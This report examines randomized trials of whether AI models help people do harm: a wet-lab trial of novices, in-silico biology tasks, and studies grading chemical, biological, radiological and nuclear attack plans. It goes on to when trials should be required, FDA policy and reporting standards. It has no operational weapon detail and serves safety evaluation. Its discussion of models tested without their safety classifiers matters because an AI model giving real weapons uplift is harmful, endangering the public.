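This null result is useful because it excludes effects that people had thought likely. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before it was known. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the trial's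 counts, runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, which excludes both the gain the researchers planned for and the one the forecasters expected.

Virologists made the worst forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but people who know the work well may underestimate how hard it is for beginners.

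The trial can't rule out a smaller gain that would still matter. Because there were so few completions in the internet-only arm, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Following the Los Alamos advice to choose a task that hardly anyone can do without AI also risks missing a small gain. Such a task can show a large effect, but if AI helps only a little, almost everyone fails in both arms.

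It also cannot exclude a large effect on a small share of people. Suppose one novice in 100 could complete a real project with AI but not without it. The chance that a group of 77 contains no such person is 0.99^77, or 46%. If the AI arm did include one, she would add a single success, which nobody could distinguish from luck.

After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change seems reasonable, because the trial tested one kind of person on part of the work. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate rose only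 to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought laboratory skill was one of several obstacles.

### The same question on a computer

A study from the same month found a much larger effect on tasks done at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI.

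Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy was 5% without AI and 17% with it, which is an increase by a factor of about 3.4. The paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, and 4.16 is consistent with that. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. Reading the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies exaggerates the gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

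Even a factor of 3.4 is a large gain, though the design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one. The other 47 each worked in one condition, usually on a single task. The researchers could see AI use on their own platform but not elsewhere.

The two studies' results more likely differ because of the kind of work involved than because one study had better models, since both gave participants models from the same few months, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A written answer can be enough to solve a problem on a computer, but someone in a laboratory also has to carry it out by hand. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what to do.

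How much AI helps may also depend on what information people already have. On one long task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the most important scientific paper, and AI no longer made a clear difference. Participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed much of AI's benefit. But they had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so the result is only weak evidence.

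### Experts and practised users

Critics of these studies say novices are the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer, so they may be able to do something dangerous with AI long before a novice can. Some past attackers were trained scientists, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

There is good reason to test people with training in biology as well as novices. Novices matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 200 million adults without training in biology and 200,000 with it, and the same tiny share of each group would attempt an attack. Because novices outnumber trained people by 1,000 to one, raising each novice's chance of success by 0.001 percentage points would add as much risk as raising each trained person's by a full point. No trial could detect a gain of 0.001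 points, but the gain that matters for trained people is larger and so easier to detect.

People with some training may be the most important group to add to these trials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. For example, a chemist who lacks one biological skill has much less to learn than an undergraduate.

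Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, explains for METR (2026) why trials with experts will be harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and research that others could misuse needs closer supervision. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. A crossover trial would remove much of that variation, with the usual risk that what participants learn in the first period affects their performance in the second.

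Another objection is that participants got less out of AI than a practised user would. Zhang and colleagues have the best evidence for this. On one test of molecular biology, AI models working alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. People with access to a correct answer often didn't ask for it or didn't accept it. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%.

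Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more in the laboratory weren't clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. They see this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results. The evidence is weak because the interval for the odds ratio is wide (0.71 to 2.73) and people may ask more questions when they are stuck.

Righetti accepts that trials like his may underestimate what AI can do in the world, because users take time to learn and other companies may build better tools around a model. But he says nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate it overall. The laboratory trial made the task easier than it would be for an attacker. It provided a working laboratory and materials, and the AI models lacked the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The missing classifiers would tend to make the trial overstate the effect of the public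 versions. Providing the laboratory helped both arms, so it probably raised their success rates, but its effect on the difference between the arms is unclear.

### Newer models and written plans

The null result also dates from mid-2025. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find where people in the AI arm had failed at assembling DNA. Only 29 of them had used both the right materials and a method that could work in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 completed the task, the count of 56 had made a lack of practical skill seem to be the main obstacle.

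Twelve successes is 41% of 29, compared with 21% of 56. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work, so the 41% doesn't show how the others would have done with good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models also handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. The forecasters had expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

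AI developers have also changed their assessments. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is a judgement about risk, not a measured effect, and Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain. Still, the 2025 trial tested much weaker models, so it provides limited evidence that current ones are safe.

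Most studies of misuse have asked people to write plans, which is quicker than laboratory work and lets researchers cover more kinds of weapon. Early studies found that AI had little effect. For example, Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND exercise with models from summer 2023, in which AI made no significant difference to how workable the plans were.

Their own study, carried out for Amazon on a model before its release, was far larger, with 527 usable participants divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the grading scale, for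 both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer met it.

The rule can raise false alarms and miss real effects. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the researchers can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work. The rule also requires improvement in both new and revised plans, so a model that helped only people starting from scratch would pass. When the danger is mass casualties, missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm, so a clear improvement in new plans alone should be enough to prompt further testing.

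Graders also can't know whether a plan would work. Gupta and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since nobody is allowed to carry out the plans. The experts rated 19% to 69% of the model's instructions as good as an expert's, depending on the scenario. Yet the model offered a material gain over public sources in only one of the four scenarios, so rating a model's instructions is a poor substitute for including a comparison arm.

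A still more recent study changed the comparator to another AI model. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection had a small group of novices write plans with either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Participants didn't know which model they had, so expectations about a brand couldn't affect the result. This design suits a company that wants to know whether its release would add to the danger from models people can already get, but Reflection acknowledges that the study was too small for a statistically significant result. Comparing two models also can't show how much either one helps compared with using no AI. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

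## When to require a trial and what can replace one

While the laboratory trial of 153 novices was running, AI companies launched four new frontier models. A trial before every release or purchase isn't realistic, because trials take time and money and their results can be out of date by the time they appear. Buyers and regulators have to decide which cases justify a trial and what evidence to accept in the others.

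### What a requirement would gain and cost

Without a requirement, suppliers have little reason to pay for a trial that might show their product doesn't work. Cheaper evidence is often misleading. Examples include developers' estimates of their own speed in METR's study and Colorado's historical records.

Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how much the buyer could lose by guessing. The insurer with 500 claims handlers loses $10,000 a month if its assistant raises on-time settlement by 2 points, and gains $10,000 a month if it raises it by 6. If both are equally likely, buying without a trial gains nothing on average. A trial that revealed the true figure would let the insurer buy only if the figure was 6 points, for an average gain of $5,000 a month, or $60,000 over a year. If a new version makes the result useless after three months, the trial is worth at most $15,000, and the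 insurer might reasonably skip it. But 50 similar insurers sharing a result that lasts a year would gain up to $3 million in total, so an industry body could justify a trial that no single member would pay for.

Some findings also last longer than others. A new model can quickly make an estimate of how much time an assistant saves outdated, while a finding that caseworkers ignore correct suggestions may hold for several versions.

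Critics also object to withholding a useful tool from half the participants. The objection is strong when good evidence already shows the tool helps, but no such evidence exists for most AI tools. An employer with too few licences has to leave some people out anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as letting managers choose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends offering AI to the comparison arm after the study.

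Imposing a tool is the harder ethical problem. Employees may feel unable to refuse a trial that their employer runs, and a claimant may not know she is in one. The same guidelines call for ethics review and for informed consent that covers the AI and the logging of how people use it. But if a hospital switches on an untested tool for everyone, it exposes more patients and learns less than if it switches the tool on for a random half. Managers will choose the full rollout if it avoids the months of approval that a trial needs.

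### Two trials a year

Luca Righetti, writing for METR, puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and says it took more than a year of dedicated work by four people. He compares that cost with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT, a biology benchmark, and $2.9 million for another, LAB-Bench. He considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, a bigger obstacle than money.

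The comparison slightly favors trials, because a developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, while a trial needs new participants each time. Righetti replies that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks within months of publication, after which a benchmark can no longer help rule out a risk. A more conclusive trial would also have cost more. The laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 600 to 800 people, or $7 million to $10 million at the same cost of about $12,400 each.

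Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes that developers run benchmarks on every model and researchers run trials only about twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. One trial could include several models, and companies could pool the funding.

This is a sensible division of labour, but the wait for evidence could be longer than six months. Suppose a trial starts every six months, lasts two months and takes another month to analyse. A company that releases a model the day after one trial starts will wait about nine months for a result from the next. Each trial also provides only a few pairs of benchmark scores and human results, so it would take several years to learn how well the benchmarks predict the human results.

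Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can still meaningfully reverse. If a trial finds a danger in a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten its safeguards. He accepts that this reasoning fails if the release can't be rolled back, if the stakes between trials are intolerably high or if the next trial is too far off. It fails most clearly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, notes that such releases are often irreversible.

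A company can also reverse a release without undoing its effects. For example, adding stronger filters in September doesn't take back instructions that someone obtained in March. The condition should therefore require that the harm be reversible as well as the release. For the worst biological risks, even a model on a company's own servers may not meet it.

The plan can work only if safeguards are ready when a trial finds a problem. Righetti points out that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took months to build, and he recommends that companies develop them early and decide in advance which results would trigger their use. He also suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting as new models appear. It would need to keep assigning some recruits to the internet-only arm. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a change in results came from better models, more experienced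 participants or better search engines.

### The bias that each substitute leaves

| Method | What it compares | Main remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized phased rollout | Offices that chance puts early and late in the queue | Little, if researchers compare offices in the same month, though the comparison ends when everyone has the tool |
| Non-random rollout | Offices that managers put early and late in the queue | Early offices may have been improving faster anyway |
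| Company A/B test | Users whom the company randomly assigns to different versions of its product | Little in the comparison itself, but the company chooses the outcomes and which results to publish |
| Before-and-after comparison | The same people without and then with the tool | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Monitoring after release | Often nothing | Nobody knows what would have happened without the tool |

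Suppose the insurer gives its assistant first to the branches whose managers ask for it. Over the next three months, a simpler claims form raises on-time settlement by 5 points in every branch. The branches that asked for the assistant gain another 3 points that they would have gained without it, and the assistant adds 2. A before-and-after comparison in those branches shows a 10-point gain. Subtracting the improvement in the other branches removes the effect of the form and leaves 5. If the insurer had chosen the branches by lot, the estimate would have averaged 2. The insurer needs 4 points to break even, so either non-random method would lead it to buy a tool that loses money.

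A randomized rollout is a stepped-wedge trial, and it should be the default for any organization that can't install a tool everywhere at once. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that an order managers have already set can come close to random if it was based on server capacity or geography, because neither depends on users' ability or motivation.

A fixed rule can also create a fair comparison. If an employer gives licences only to staff with less than two years' service, those with 23 months should be much like those with 25. A sudden difference in performance at the cutoff is probably due to the tool. This method, called regression discontinuity, is one of the fallbacks the 33 guidelines recommend when a trial isn't feasible. It estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff, and it fails if another policy changes at the same point.

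A/B tests avoid these assignment problems, but companies usually judge them by what the product already records, such as clicks or renewed subscriptions. These measures can rise while users' work gets worse. Selective publication is just as serious a problem. A supplier that runs 20 independent tests of useless features has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant benefit to advertise. Buyers should ask for a list of all the tests a supplier has run.

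Monitoring can find rare harms that no affordable trial would detect. A harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people, but it will affect about 100 of a million users. Monitoring is much worse at detecting an increase in something common, such as missed diagnoses, unless some people still work without the tool.

### How much deployed AI has been tested

Few AI tools for primary care have evidence from a trial. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed studies published between 2011 and 2025 in which clinicians used such tools with real patients. It found ten, none of them about a large language model. Six were randomized trials, and only two of those measured outcomes that matter directly to patients.

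Neither trial showed a benefit. In a trial of 184 children with asthma, 12% of those whose clinicians had AI assistance suffered an attack, compared with 15% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a trial of 724 physiotherapy patients, 59.7% of the AI arm had a clinically important improvement in function, compared with 70.3% of the comparison arm. That gap was smaller than the trial's preset 15% threshold for clinical importance. The physiotherapists mostly used the tool to confirm what they already did.

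Other studies found improvements at earlier steps in care, such as diagnosis. When AI read heart tracings, doctors diagnosed a weak heartbeat in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% without it, but the review found no evidence that these patients ended up healthier. One of the non-randomized studies reported that successful treatment of urinary infections rose from 75% to 80%, and to 83% among clinicians confirmed to have used the tool. Jain and colleagues judged this study at serious risk of bias, and the larger gain among users may have arisen because better clinicians were more likely to use the tool. Researchers rarely planned to measure harms such as false reassurance, so the review could draw no conclusions about safety.

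Regulatory clearance can't replace a trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device cleared in the United States by December 2025. Only 34 (2.5%) had a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Such searches can miss studies that don't name the device, and a tool that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures deaths. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a cleared product has been shown to help patients.

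### What regulators asked for in 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened some of its rules in 2026. American law excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers that exclusion. One condition is that a professional can independently review the basis for the advice instead of relying mainly on the software. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes a new exception for software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. FDA also withdrew guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). Many older policies remain, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical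 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the changes aren't a fundamental shift.

The exclusion makes sense only if professionals can tell good advice from bad. The health workers in the Nigerian trial were barely better than chance at this. American doctors have much more training, and a trial could test whether they are better at judging a particular tool's advice.

In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the evidence needed under FDA's approach would depend on how independently the software acts and how serious an error would be. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that evaluation before release would combine benchmarks with clinical confirmation. But Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on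 Regulatory Approach* notes that the paper sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and in October officials from FDA and its British counterpart were still discussing frameworks suited to generative AI.

An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies sell products without prior authorization while they collect real-world data, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. People tend to seek therapy when they feel at their worst, and many would improve anyway, so comparing their scores before and after could make even a useless service look effective. Offering the service to a random half of the waiting list first would solve this at little extra cost.

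### What researchers should report

Reporting standards for trials come mainly from checklists that journals endorse. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 2010 checklist with a 30-item one and says that nobody should use the old version. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for AI, but they were written to accompany the 2010 checklist, so researchers currently have to combine them with the 2025 checklist themselves.

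| What readers need to know | Source of the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Where to find the registration, protocol and planned analysis | CONSORT 2025 |
| Whom each analysis includes, in which arm, and how researchers handled missing results | CONSORT 2025 |
| How researchers looked for harms | CONSORT 2025 |
| What each arm actually received, including other help | CONSORT 2025 |
| The AI's version, the skills users needed, how they acted on its output and what errors it made | CONSORT-AI |
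| How much people in each arm used AI | The 33 guidelines |
| Any support from an AI company, including free access to its model | The 33 guidelines |

Following the second row strictly would have spared readers of the Kenyan clinic trial its two conflicting accounts of who was excluded.

Ko and colleagues found that only 9 of 74 reports on medical trials of generative AI cited the AI checklist. Those nine fully reported 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% in the rest, though this may be because careful researchers are more likely to cite a checklist. No report fully described how the researchers handled poor-quality input. The checklist item on this was written with data such as scans in mind, and it fits badly when the input is text a patient types into a chatbot.

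Researchers can't publish everything from a trial of misuse. For benchmark tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The same arrangement would suit a trial on weapons.

The paper proposing the 33 guidelines acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following all of them improves research. It also advises against adopting only some of them, because a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. Following all 33 is too demanding for an employer with a small research budget. A randomized rollout with one outcome fixed in advance and honest reporting of usage would break several guidelines but still be far better than a before-and-after comparison.

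### A stricter threshold for statistical significance

The guidelines recommend a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. They also recommend describing results with words such as "suggestive" and "strong" rather than just calling them significant or not.

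A young field produces many false alarms. Suppose researchers run 1,000 trials and the AI has a real effect in 100 of them. With an 80% chance of detecting each real effect, they will find 80. At a significance threshold of 0.05, they will also get about 45 false alarms from the other 900 trials, so 36% of their positive results will be wrong. At 0.005, they will get four or five false alarms, and about 5% of their positive results will be wrong.

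Keeping the 80% chance of detection at the stricter threshold of 0.005 requires about 70% more people. The factor of 7.85 in the formula for the Kenyan trial becomes 13.3, which would have raised the number of patients needed from about 7,700 to 13,000. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires roughly 330 to 590 people in total at this threshold. The median study that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants.

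If researchers adopt the 0.005 threshold without enlarging the trial, the chance of detecting a real effect falls from 80% to about 50%. That makes the threshold a poor choice when looking for harm. Suppose the insurer's assistant raises wrongful refusals from 4% to 5%. A trial with 6,700 claims in each arm would miss this increase one time in five at 0.05 and half the time at 0.005. Under the guidelines, researchers should report all harms, whether or not they are statistically significant, which partly addresses the problem. Decision-makers should also investigate a serious harm on weaker evidence than they would accept for a benefit.

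The stricter threshold does suit a claim that a tool is safe. In the earlier example with 6,000 claims in each arm, the 95% interval for the increase in wrongful refusals ended at 0.9 points, just inside the margin of 1 point. The 0.005 standard requires a 99.5% interval, which ends at about 1.2 points, so the tool would no longer pass. An insurer that wants strong proof of safety would need a larger trial.

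### A procedure for deciding

1. Estimate the stakes. Consider how much harm a wrong output could do, how many people it could reach and whether someone would catch it first. If mistakes are cheap and easy to spot, skip the trial and monitor the tool.
2. Work out what switching the tool off would undo. If serious harm would remain, get the evidence before release. If not, collect it during a phased rollout.
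3. Write down which results would change the decision. If no plausible result would, a trial is a waste of money. A test on old cases may settle the matter, as may an existing trial with a similar tool, similar users and the same comparator.
4. Check whether enough people will take part and whether the result will arrive while it is still useful. If so, run the trial. If not, use the least biased substitute available, and limit the damage from a mistake by starting small and having a person approve the tool's decisions.

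| Decision | Stakes | Reversible? | Uncertainty | Trial feasible? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give staff a tool for drafting internal emails | Low | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Check usage and complaints before renewing |
| Buy the insurer's claims assistant | Moderate | Mostly, through appeals | High | Yes | Randomize the order of the rollout and set a margin for wrongful refusals |
| Install an AI adviser in a country's public clinics | High | Partly | High | Yes, with many clinics | Require a randomized rollout that measures patient outcomes before covering the whole country |
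| Publish the weights of a model that might help people make weapons | Extreme | No | High | Only with harmless stand-in tasks | Run the trial first, and keep the weights private unless it rules out a dangerous gain |

The last case is the hardest, because a small trial of stand-in tasks will rarely rule out a dangerous gain. The developer would often have to withhold the weights without proof that the model is dangerous, which would hurt researchers and companies that would have used them well. But the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If it withholds them, it can still offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights later if better evidence supports doing so.
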